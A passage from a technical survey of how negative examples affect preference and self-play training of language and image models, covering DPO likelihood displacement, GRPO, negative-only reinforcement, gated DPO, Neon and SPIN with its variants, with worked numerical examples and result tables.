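This is a reason to prefer fresh negatives. A rollout of the current policy tends to be fairly probable under it, while an answer written by another model or an earlier version may be very improbable. A fresh negative also goes stale if training keeps using it, because each pass over the data lowers its probability further. The replay stores in the previous section avoid this problem because their old rollouts train only the discriminator and don't directly change the policy's probabilities.

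Ren and Sutherland tested the idea with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs, using models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions and random text, and almost all of them fell. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the policy's most probable next token at every position in each chosen answer. The total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. The policy had become much more confident in the tokens it already rated most probable, whether or not anyone preferred them. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training, and they warn that methods that repeatedly train a model on its own outputs could amplify the bias.

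DPO's updates shrink once the model has separated the preferred answer in a pair from the rejected one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, argues that they often don't shrink enough. With "easy" negatives, which the model already gives a low probability, the rejected answer's part of the gradient remains disproportionately large.

Ren and Sutherland tried a counterintuitive remedy. Before DPO, they fine-tuned the model on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected answers would be probable when DPO began to penalise them. The model was slightly worse at first, winning 47% of comparisons against one trained the usual way, with ChatGPT as judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude.

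### When the preferred answer also becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on how much the chosen answer's log-probability rises relative to the rejected one's. The example in the first section raised the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and lowered the rejected one's by 3, for a loss of 0.47. Lowering the chosen answer's by 2 and the rejected one's by 7 gives the same loss. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers both fall. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, such as a rephrasing, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

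They produced it in about the smallest setting possible. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree in a single token. After ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they trained the model with DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens. The table gives the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
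|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None notable |

In the last row, the probability went to variants of "yes" with different capitalization or spacing, so the displacement was benign. When the two tokens meant nearly the same thing, the probability often went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

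Razin and colleagues explain this using the geometry of the model's embeddings. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and each token has its own list, the unembedding. A token's logit is the inner product of the two. To widen the gap between the logits of "No" and "Never", training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never". If the two unembeddings are similar, the subtraction cancels most of both, and the remaining direction may align only weakly with the unembedding of "No".

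An example with invented numbers shows how "Yes" can benefit. Each word has a vector whose first coordinate represents agreement and whose second represents plainness: "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−3, 0) and "Yes" is (2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 1), and a step in that direction changes the logit of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both. This happens because "Never" is the stronger denial, so moving away from it means moving towards agreement.

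For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H^+$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings at each position of the preferred answer and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one, then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \| H^+ \|^2$$

where the first term is an inner product. A high score means that the answers look alike to the model. To test the score, they trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more the preferred answers' probability fell, and with low scores it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

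### Losing refusals by training on them

The most worrying result comes from an experiment by Razin and colleagues, who wanted two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more often and used the models' own responses as negatives. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge preferred refusals to compliance. The models were already fairly cautious, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of requests. In those cases, a reward model picked the better refusal, and the other became the negative.

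DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drop on unseen requests was similar. Nobody had asked the models to be more helpful or rewarded them for complying. The rejected refusals became negatives because every pair needs a rejected response, not because they were bad answers, and penalising them made refusals in general less likely.

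Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Most of those pairs contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer. Adding a loss term that directly raises the preferred answer's probability also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Razin and colleagues don't claim displacement is always harmful, since DPO has improved many models at following instructions. In ordinary chat many answers are acceptable, so probability lost by the preferred answer can often go to another good one.

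The experiment also suggests that fresh negatives have limits. Both responses came from the model being trained, so neither was improbable at the start. Sampling from that model reduces the risk of squeezing, but it also tends to produce pairs of similar responses.

### Does squeezing explain displacement?

Ren and Sutherland suggested that squeezing explains why preferred responses lose probability. Razin and colleagues dispute this by proving that the preferred response can never lose probability in the same simplified model, where the hidden embedding stays fixed and each response is one token.

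The proof is easy to follow using the update shown earlier. Raising the preferred token adds $\eta$ to its logit and subtracts $\eta p_i$ from every logit. Lowering the rejected token subtracts $\eta$ from its logit and adds $\eta p_i$ to every logit. The $p_i$ terms cancel, so only two logits change and the squeezing disappears. If the second of the three responses is preferred to the third, one step changes the probabilities from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.41, 0.56 and 0.03.

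Ren and Sutherland accept that the positive and negative updates can cancel, but point out that this requires both to act in the same context. Once two longer answers diverge, the model is predicting different tokens after different text, so the positive update in one context need not offset the negative update in the other. They argue that squeezing still dominates when the contexts are dissimilar.

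The two accounts therefore cover different cases. Squeezing with fixed embeddings can't explain why "No" lost to "Yes" in the single-token experiments, where both pushes acted in the same context. Similar embeddings explain that case well, but they don't explain as well why the top token gained so much at every position of long answers written by other models. Both effects probably occur in real training.

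*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence that training on one answer affects others. In its idealised analysis, a DPO step makes a response more probable if the response wins more of its comparisons than the model implies. At the start the model implies a 50% win rate for every response, so one that wins 70% of the time becomes more probable until the model also implies 70%. When the researchers trained on a single pair, one step had the predicted effect, and a response similar in meaning to the winner also became more probable. When they trained on a whole dataset, many winning responses became less probable. They attribute this partly to similar meanings, because an update meant for one answer also changes the probability of answers to other prompts.

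### Correct answers that barely gain

In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of the problem in GRPO, even though GRPO samples fresh answers and usually trains on each batch only briefly, which should protect it. They sampled eight answers to each maths question, kept the questions with both right and wrong answers, and made a single GRPO update for each one, always from the same starting model. The correct answers' log-probability hardly rose for many questions, and fell for some. They call this lazy likelihood displacement.

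Repeating the updates without the negative part usually raised the probability of the correct answers much more, sometimes several times as much. The affected questions tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. In one case, the model had solved the problem but given its answer in the wrong format. GRPO penalizes every token of a wrong answer equally, including those in sound steps that also appear in correct answers.

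The problem may grow as the policy improves. In the earlier example with 48 right answers out of 64, each wrong answer had three times the weight of a right one. A policy that solves most problems probably makes subtler mistakes, so the most heavily penalized answers may be the ones with the most correct reasoning.

Dropping the negative examples and training on positives alone lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average performance by 1.3% compared with GRPO, even though its correct answers gained more probability. Deng and colleagues instead kept the negatives but reduced the penalty on the tokens where it would do most to hold back the correct answers. Their method, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), finds these tokens by using the model's hidden embeddings to compare each token of a wrong answer with the correct answers in the same group. This improved on GRPO in models with 0.5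 to 3 billion parameters.

### Training on mistakes alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested training without positive examples. A program checked the model's answers to 7,500 maths problems. One version of training used only the wrong answers, lowering their probability, and another used only the right ones.

They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 also reflects how varied the answers are, since a model that always gives the same answer gains nothing from more tries. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as percentages.

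| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with right answers at one tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training only on wrong answers, by lowering their probability, raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points and left pass@256 unchanged. Training only on right answers also improved accuracy but lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. The AIME results show the same pattern but are less certain, because that test has only 30 problems and a difference of 6.6 points is two problems. In a second model, Qwen3-4B, training only on right answers brought no improvement, while training on wrong answers brought MATH accuracy to 94.0%.

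The contrast is odd because the two objectives are nearly the same. The probabilities of all right and wrong answers add up to one, so lowering the total for wrong answers raises the total for right ones by the same amount. The two basic updates are identical when averaged over every possible rollout. The difference in results probably comes largely from training on a few sampled answers at a time. Suppose a model solves a problem in two correct ways, each half the time. A positive update with $\eta = 1$ on the solution it samples moves the split to 73% and 27%, which makes that solution more likely to be sampled and reinforced again. Training only on wrong answers would leave the split unchanged, because the model never answers this problem incorrectly.

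Zhu and colleagues describe this stopping rule as one of the method's advantages. Another is that a token with a probability near 1 is barely penalized when it appears in a wrong answer, because the penalty is proportional to $1 - p_y$. This helps preserve common grammar. They also observe that the other tokens' logits rise in proportion to their current probabilities, which they see as a way of preserving what the model already knows. The same formula produces squeezing. When the model's most probable step is wrong, the penalty shifts probability to the next most probable steps, but when the wrong step is rare, it mostly reinforces the most probable one. That is useful if the most probable step is right, but it still makes other valid approaches less likely.

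Negative examples therefore tend to preserve the variety of a model's outputs when they are probable under the current policy and clearly different from good answers, and when training stops penalising them once the model stops making the mistake. They tend to destroy that variety when training keeps lowering the probability of text the model no longer produces, or of text that shares most of its steps with good answers.

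Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates on wrong answers alone, so the protections Zhu and colleagues describe don't last indefinitely. It did not decline this way when training also included right answers at a tenth of their usual weight. The experiments mainly used Qwen models, which are already strong at mathematics. A weaker model's next-best answers may be no better than the mistakes they replace.

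### Weakening the push

Several methods keep the negatives but limit how strongly training lowers their probability. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by a factor below 1. They found preference pairs that differed by only a few words, and one in which both answers were "Female." For 71.4% of test pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, a small training step that lowered the rejected answer's probability would also have lowered the chosen answer's. Their change made chosen answers more probable than DPO did but narrowed the gap between chosen and rejected answers, so they recommend a factor close to 1.

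Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weaken the push only where the rejected answer is already improbable. They multiply its term by a gate

$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(s - \tau)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected answer's tokens. With their settings, $\alpha = 50$ and $\tau = 0.10$, the gate is 0.99 at $s = 0.2$, 0.5 at $s = 0.1$ and 0.02 at $s = 0.02$. Training treats the gate as a fixed number at each step, so the model can't lower its loss by manipulating it. The gate also keeps the loss from flattening out as soon as the rejected answer becomes improbable, so the chosen answer continues to receive upward pushes.

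The table shows changes in log-probability for a model with 410 million parameters, relative to the model before preference training.

| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extra fine-tuning on rejected answers, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
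| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Plain DPO made a typical chosen answer about 150,000 times less probable, even though the gap between chosen and rejected answers looked excellent. Gating reversed this drop and left unrelated text mostly unaffected. Cal-DPO, which ties the implied rewards to fixed targets, did almost as well on the chosen answers without a gate.

DPO-Shift hardly helped here, and Ren and Sutherland's extra fine-tuning didn't help much either, at least for the chosen answers. These results don't refute the earlier ones, since Ren and Sutherland also judged the quality of the answers and Yang and colleagues used much larger models. They do suggest that how well these fixes work depends on the model, data and settings. The gate's threshold also needs adjusting for some combinations of model and dataset.

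Changing the data does more than changing the loss. Kim and colleagues show that a policy can minimise the DPO loss while giving any amount of probability to answers outside the dataset, because the loss constrains only the ratios between answers in the dataset. They recommend repeated rounds of training that update the reference policy and use new pairs from the updated policy or another source of good answers. In a simplified model, they prove that more frequent high-quality responses strengthen the training signal. Sampling new answers from the updated policy also lets training account for where the displaced probability went, provided that someone can judge those answers.

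### Steering image models away from their own output

Image generators offer a different use of negatives, in which nobody grades the outputs. Training a generator on its own images as positives usually makes it worse. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues proposed going in the opposite direction. Their method SIMS, from *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), applies to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. It works as follows:

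1. Generate images with the base model.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on those images.
3. At each step of generation, combine the two models' predictions $s$ as $(1+\omega)\,s_{\text{base}} - \omega\, s_{\text{copy}}$, where $\omega$ sets how far to move away from the copy.

The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower values are better. SIMS reached an FID of 1.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, both records at the time.

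Neon, which Alemohammad and other colleagues introduced in 2025, moves the correction into the model's parameters. It also fine-tunes a copy on the model's own images, then reverses the change:

$$\theta_{\text{Neon}} = \theta_{\text{base}} - w\,(\theta_{\text{copy}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Neon leaves only one model, so generation takes no more compute than before. It works with as few as 1,000 generated images. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, it improved the xAR-L model's FID from 1.28 to 1.02 with 0.36% more training compute.

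Penalising a model's own samples indiscriminately should have no average effect, as the three-response example showed. Neon works because image models don't usually sample from their exact distribution. Their samplers favour probable images, so a copy trained on the samples learns a sharpened version of that distribution. Suppose the base model's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the copy learns 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Moving the base model's logits away from the copy's by half the difference gives probabilities of 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

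This helps only if the base model was too narrow. With $w = 1$, the same calculation makes all three options equally likely, and a larger $w$ makes the rarest option the most common. Choosing $w$ requires comparing the generated images with real ones, because the right value can't be determined from the generated images alone.

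## Self-play fine-tuning against human demonstrations

Pushing an image model away from its own samples helps only up to a point, and finding that point requires real images. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), the method used in the Southampton example, includes real data in every update by pairing each of the model's answers with a demonstration. The demonstrations in all the experiments below come from UltraChat.

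### One model in both roles

Chen and colleagues present the method as a game. The main player is a scoring function $f$ that learns to score demonstrations above answers from the current model, $\pi_k$. The opponent is a new policy that tries to earn high scores from $f$ without moving far from $\pi_k$:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ f(x,y) \right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( \pi \,\|\, \pi_k \right)$$

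This is the RLHF objective again, so the best policy is $\pi_k$ reweighted by $e^{f/\beta}$. GAIL would now train two networks in turn. SPIN needs only one, because it restricts $f$ to functions that a language model can define:

$$f(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)}$$

With this $f$, the factor $e^{f/\beta}$ equals $\pi_\theta/\pi_k$. Multiplying it by $\pi_k$ leaves $\pi_\theta$. The model that defines the best scorer is therefore already the opponent's best reply, and there is no second training step. The loss for each round is

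$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[ \log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_k(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_k(y^- \mid x)} \right) \right]$$

where $y^+$ is a demonstration and $y^-$ comes from $\pi_k$. This is the DPO loss with the previous model as both the source of negatives and the reference policy. One round goes as follows:

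1. The current model writes an answer to each prompt in the dataset.
2. Each answer becomes the negative in a pair whose positive is the demonstration.
3. A copy of the model trains on these pairs, with the current model frozen as the reference.
4. The trained copy replaces the current model.

Chen and colleagues allow any convex loss that falls as the gap between the two scores grows. They chose the logistic loss because a linear loss has no lower limit, so training could keep reducing it forever by driving the probability of the model's old answers towards zero.

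### Where the process can stop

By the convergence theorem, if the model's distribution already equals that of the demonstrations, leaving the model unchanged minimises the loss for every $\beta$. Otherwise, there is some value of $\beta$ for which changing the model would lower the loss. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the distribution of the demonstrations and that the loss is an average over unlimited samples. It proves that this distribution is the only one at which the process can stop for every $\beta$, but not that the process reaches it.

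For the logistic loss, Chen and colleagues also worked out the exact result of a round:

$$\pi_{k+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_k(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This is the update from the earlier two-response example, where each round multiplied the remaining error in the log-odds by $1 - 1/\beta$. The experiments used $\beta = 0.1$ in every round except the last, which gives a factor of −9. If the demonstrations contain response A 80% of the time and the model starts at 20%, a single exact round would raise the probability of A to nearly 1, and the next would lower it to nearly 0. With $\beta = 5$, the value used in the last round, the factor is 0.8, so the error would shrink by only 20% per round.

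Nothing that drastic happened, presumably because training stopped long before reaching the minimum. Each round made two passes over the data with a very small learning rate. So each step was limited mostly by the length and speed of training, which the theorem leaves out. The theorem would not guarantee stability if someone trained longer at $\beta = 0.1$.

### The original results

The early 2024 experiments with SPIN started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that Hugging Face had already fine-tuned on UltraChat. Four rounds of SPIN raised its average over six benchmarks from 58.14 to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and then 63.16. Another epoch of ordinary fine-tuning on the same data instead lowered the average to 57.23. A version that Hugging Face had trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs graded by GPT-4 scored 61.31, which SPIN passed in its second round without using any grades.

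Two benchmarks account for most of the gain. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 26.76 to 38.97, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose from 43.73 to 54.90. Winogrande and MMLU, which test common sense and general knowledge, each fell slightly. Training on new negatives in the second round raised the score further than training for more epochs on the first round's pairs, which levelled off.

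In one published example, the prompt is a question about how Horsham's economic growth compares with that of nearby towns. The demonstration opens with a disclaimer about having no access to the latest data and recommends official statistics. After three rounds of training, the model's answer opens with a similar disclaimer, but then cites a 2019 report with growth forecasts of 2.3% a year for Horsham and 2.8% for the south-east of England. Those figures are probably invented. If so, comparison with demonstrations had taught the model to include the disclaimer but not to avoid making up data.

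Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the method has a limit. Its target is a fixed set of answers, so a model that matched it perfectly would have nothing more to learn from the method.

### Later runs were less steady

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran SPIN for five rounds on two 7-billion-parameter models and averaged their scores on ten benchmarks. Wang and colleagues' earlier work on SPACE did the same for one of the models, with slightly different benchmarks.

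| Model and benchmarks | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, 2026 set | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| Mistral-7B, 2026 set | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
| Mistral-7B, SPACE set | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |

Zephyr-7B, the model from the original experiments, kept a gain of about two points but lost some of it after the third round. Mistral-7B ended roughly where it began. Scores on individual benchmarks varied more than the averages. In the SPACE run, the GSM8K score went from 38.29 to 32.85, then to 40.26, 34.87 and 34.70.

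The 2026 experiments did not exactly repeat the original ones. They used only new answers for training in each round, while Chen and colleagues also included answers from the previous round. This may have made the original results more stable.

Wang and colleagues also found a mismatch between SPIN's reward and what the model would write. In the second round on Zephyr-7B, the demonstration had the higher reward but the lower log-likelihood in nearly half the pairs. This can happen because the reward measures only the change in log-probability since the previous round. For example, if a demonstration's log-probability rises from −120 to −115 while that of the model's answer falls from −60 to −70, the demonstration has the higher reward even though the model's answer is still far more probable.

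This figure alone is weak evidence of a fault. If the model had copied the source of the demonstrations perfectly, both answers in a pair would come from the same distribution, and the demonstration would have the lower likelihood half the time. The averages are stronger evidence, because a perfect copy would show no gap between them. Demonstrations were more likely than generated answers in the first round, but less likely in the second and third. The SPACE experiments also showed likelihood displacement. Under SPIN, the demonstrations' reward fell in the first round, and the margin grew only because the generated answers' reward fell faster.

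### Does the signal vanish?

Wang and colleagues explain the instability the same way in both papers. As the model improves, its answers come to resemble the demonstrations. When the two are identical, the terms inside $\sigma$ cancel and the loss is $\log 2$ for every policy. Training then no longer favors any policy, so the model can drift.

This is correct for a single pair of identical answers, but it doesn't follow for the loss as a whole, because two sources with the same distribution can still produce different answers. Suppose both give A half the time and B half the time. A quarter of the pairs have A as the demonstration and B as the negative, and another quarter have the reverse. If the model moves towards A so that the scaled gap between them becomes 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31 on the first kind of pair but rises to 1.31 on the second. The average across the two kinds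 rises from 0.69 to 0.81, so the move increases the loss.

The general reason is Jensen's inequality, which Chen and colleagues used to prove the first half of their theorem. For a convex function, the average of its values at $d$ and $-d$ is never below its value at zero, and for a strictly convex one, such as the logistic loss, it is higher unless $d$ is zero. When the two distributions are equal and every answer is possible, any change to the model's distribution therefore raises the expected logistic loss. The vanishing argument holds in expectation for a linear loss, where gains and losses cancel exactly, but the experiments with Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B used the logistic loss.

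The following is analysis, not a published result. The more likely problem is that the useful signal becomes small compared with what the model can gain by memorising. In the example where demonstrations give A 80% of the time, a model that gives A 20% of the time can lower its expected loss by 0.32, but one that gives A 70% of the time can lower it by only 0.013. Real answers are long, so two answers to the same prompt are almost never identical, and the dataset has only one demonstration per prompt. A model that memorises which text was the demonstration can therefore push the training loss towards zero, a reduction of 0.69, however similar its own answers have become to the demonstrations.

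Resetting the reference policy at the start of every round makes this worse, because both log-ratios return to zero and each pair again gets a weight of one half. The hundredth round would therefore start with the same weight on each pair as the first, even if the demonstrations and the model's answers differed mostly by chance.

Some measurements fit this account. Li and colleagues found that the size of SPIN's gradient fell from about 10,000 to about 0.0001 during training, while the rewards grew large. One would expect both once training has separated the pairs almost completely. If the pairs had become indistinguishable, the rewards would have stayed near zero. This doesn't prove that the model memorised incidental differences, since there are real differences to find early in training. Measuring the margin on held-out prompts would help to distinguish memorisation from learning real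 differences.

### Adding the first model's answers

T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, adds a third answer to each pair: one from the model as it was before any self-play, written once and kept. Calling this answer $y^0$, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y^+) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y^-)\big) + w \log \sigma\big(\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y^-) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y^0)\big)\Big]$$

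with the prompt left out for brevity. The first term compares the demonstration with the latest answer, and the second compares the latest answer with the original one. The idea is that the second comparison still gives training a direction when the first no longer does. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ and $w = 0.1$, except in the first round, where the latest and original answers come from the same model and $w$ is zero.

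The loss has no reference policy. In the opponent's objective, an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty, so the best policy is proportional to $e^{f/\alpha}$ and $f$ becomes $\alpha \log \pi_\theta$. A response with a higher reward therefore always has a higher likelihood. Dropping the reference model also saves enough memory to roughly offset what the third answer uses.

The table compares average scores on Zephyr-7B with and without the second comparison.

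| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN without the original answers | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
| T-SPIN | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

Supervised fine-tuning reached 42.01 with 200,000 demonstrations and 40.65 with the 50,000 that T-SPIN used. On Mistral-7B, T-SPIN finished at 45.02, while supervised fine-tuning on the full set reached 44.17.

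If the vanishing argument is right, the method without the original answers (the middle row) should do worse in later rounds, when the latest answers are closest to the demonstrations. Its average dipped in the second round and then levelled off, although individual benchmarks still moved up and down. The original answers clearly helped, but most of their benefit came in the second round, which is early for the signal to have vanished.

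Nearly nine-tenths of T-SPIN's gain over the starting model came from two of the ten benchmarks, GSM8K and IFEval. IFEval checks whether a model obeys instructions such as writing more than 400 words. The published example also suggests that much of what the model learned was the form of an answer. Asked to write a thank-you card to an organisation that had helped in a crisis, the starting model listed ten questions about the organisation. After two rounds it wrote five questions followed by a letter, and after three it wrote only the letter, with an opening much like the demonstration's.

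The second comparison labels a later answer as better than the first model's only because it is later. It also keeps penalising text that the policy no longer produces, which is when squeezing is worst. The small weight probably limits both problems.

### Scoring each answer separately

Instead of comparing the two answers in a pair, SPACE classifies each on its own as a demonstration or a generated answer, as in noise-contrastive estimation. With $r(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_k(y)\big)$ and equal numbers of both, the loss is

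$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPACE}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[ \log \sigma\big(r(y^+)\big) + \log \sigma\big(-r(y^-)\big) \right]$$

The best classifier's log-odds equal the log density ratio, here $\log(p_{\mathrm{data}}/\pi_k)$. Since SPACE uses $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_k)$ as the log-odds, the best $\pi_\theta$ is $p_{\mathrm{data}}$.

The separate terms stop training from sacrificing the demonstration. Take the two cases from the previous section, with $\beta = 1$ for SPIN:

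| Change in log-probability | SPIN loss | SPACE loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Demonstration +2, model's answer −3 | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Demonstration −2, model's answer −7 | 0.007 | 2.13 |

SPIN's loss is the same in the last two rows, while SPACE's rises above its starting value when the demonstration becomes less likely. In the experiments, the demonstrations' reward rose under SPACE. SPACE's loss also behaves sensibly when the two answers in a pair are identical, since it is then lowest at $r = 0$.

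Wang and colleagues proved that exact training with SPACE reaches the distribution of the demonstrations and that later rounds stay there. SPIN's own theorem already guarantees the second property, though they present it as an advantage over SPIN. With $\beta = 1$ and unlimited data, an exact SPIN round gives the same result as SPACE. Any advantage of SPACE therefore has to come from how it behaves with limited data.

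On Mistral-7B, the method's average score rose in each of five rounds, from 48.42 to 50.18, 51.48, 51.83, 52.03 and finally 52.43, while SPIN ended at 48.57. Scores improved most on IFEval, followed by TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Generating three answers per demonstration instead of one raised the first-round average from 50.18 to 51.25, but by the third round both versions scored 51.83. Generating seven answers did no better than three and took more than four times as long as generating one.

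### Playing against a mixture of past models

Another way to stabilize the loop is to change which models the negatives come from. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* that SPIN's published code draws negatives equally from the two latest models, while the formal algorithm uses only the latest. They tested both versions on Gemma-2B, a smaller model, with 100,000 pairs in each round after the first.

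| Average over six benchmarks | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model only | 46.63 | 46.57 | 46.69 |
| Two latest models | 46.65 | 47.19 | 47.60 |

The mixture helped a little, and over half of the final difference came from GSM8K. In the first round, both versions draw their negatives from the base model alone, so the difference between their scores is a rough measure of noise. That difference was 1.1 points on GSM8K, compared with 3.1 in the third round.

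Fictitious play takes this further. In game theory, it means responding to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. Here, the negative examples come equally from all earlier models. Alami and colleagues found slight gains in writing, the humanities and science on a conversation benchmark, with a small loss in reasoning in one version. They consider it a viable alternative to SPIN from the third round onwards.

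They also added a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. Together with SPIN's own penalty, it amounts to a single one with the reference policy

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \propto \pi_k^{\,a}\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}^{\,1-a}$$

where $a$ is between 0 and 1. Unlike the previous model, the base model is an anchor. Its cost shows up in the two-response example: with $\beta = 1$ and $a = 0.95$, exact training settles at 77.8% for response A instead of the demonstrations' 80%, because the base model keeps pulling it back. In the experiments, values of $a$ below 0.8 kept the model so close to the base that it hardly improved, so the reported results use 0.95. They show better scores than plain SPIN on some kinds of question, mainly in the humanities and science.

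The theory behind DPO assumes that rejected answers come from the reference policy, and both kinds of mixture violate this assumption. Alami and colleagues tried to satisfy it by training a separate sampler for the combined reference policy. Performance got worse from the second round onward, and they concluded that the sampler needed more work.

### SPIN as adversarial imitation

Chen and colleagues had noted the resemblance to GAIL. Li and colleagues made it precise by writing both methods as a single game, in which a reward function tries to separate expert from policy and the policy tries to close the gap:

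$$\max_r \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[ h\big( \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathrm{expert}}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] \big) - \psi(r) \Big]$$

The function $h$ transforms the gap, and $\psi$ penalises some rewards more than others. Together they determine which distance between the two distributions the policy reduces.

| Method | Transformation of the gap | Penalty on the reward | Distance reduced |
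|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN with a linear loss | None | None, up to a maximum size | Total variation |
| SPIN with the logistic loss | Logistic | None, up to a maximum size | KL divergence |
| SPIF | None | Average squared reward | Chi-squared, to an equal mixture |
| GAIL | None | A function chosen to suit a classifier | Jensen-Shannon |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The chi-squared divergence is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the probability under the second distribution. For SPIF, the second distribution is an equal mixture of expert and policy.

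The equivalence in the table holds only loosely for the logistic version, which is the one people use. The general formula transforms the average gap, while SPIN transforms the gap in each pair and then averages. By Jensen's inequality these are not the same, and the difference makes leaving the policy unchanged the only minimum when the distributions match. Li and colleagues prove the KL result for a two-stage surrogate of SPIN's training. Even so, SPIN's policy is also its discriminator, so we should expect the false negatives and memorised details that trouble discriminators in robotics to appear here as well.

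The table also exposes a weakness in SPIN. Its two rows assume that rewards have a maximum size, but SPIN never enforces one. Its reward is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_k)$, which falls without limit as an answer's probability approaches zero. SPIF (self-play imitation fine-tuning), the method that Li and colleagues propose, keeps this form of reward but trains it towards fixed targets:

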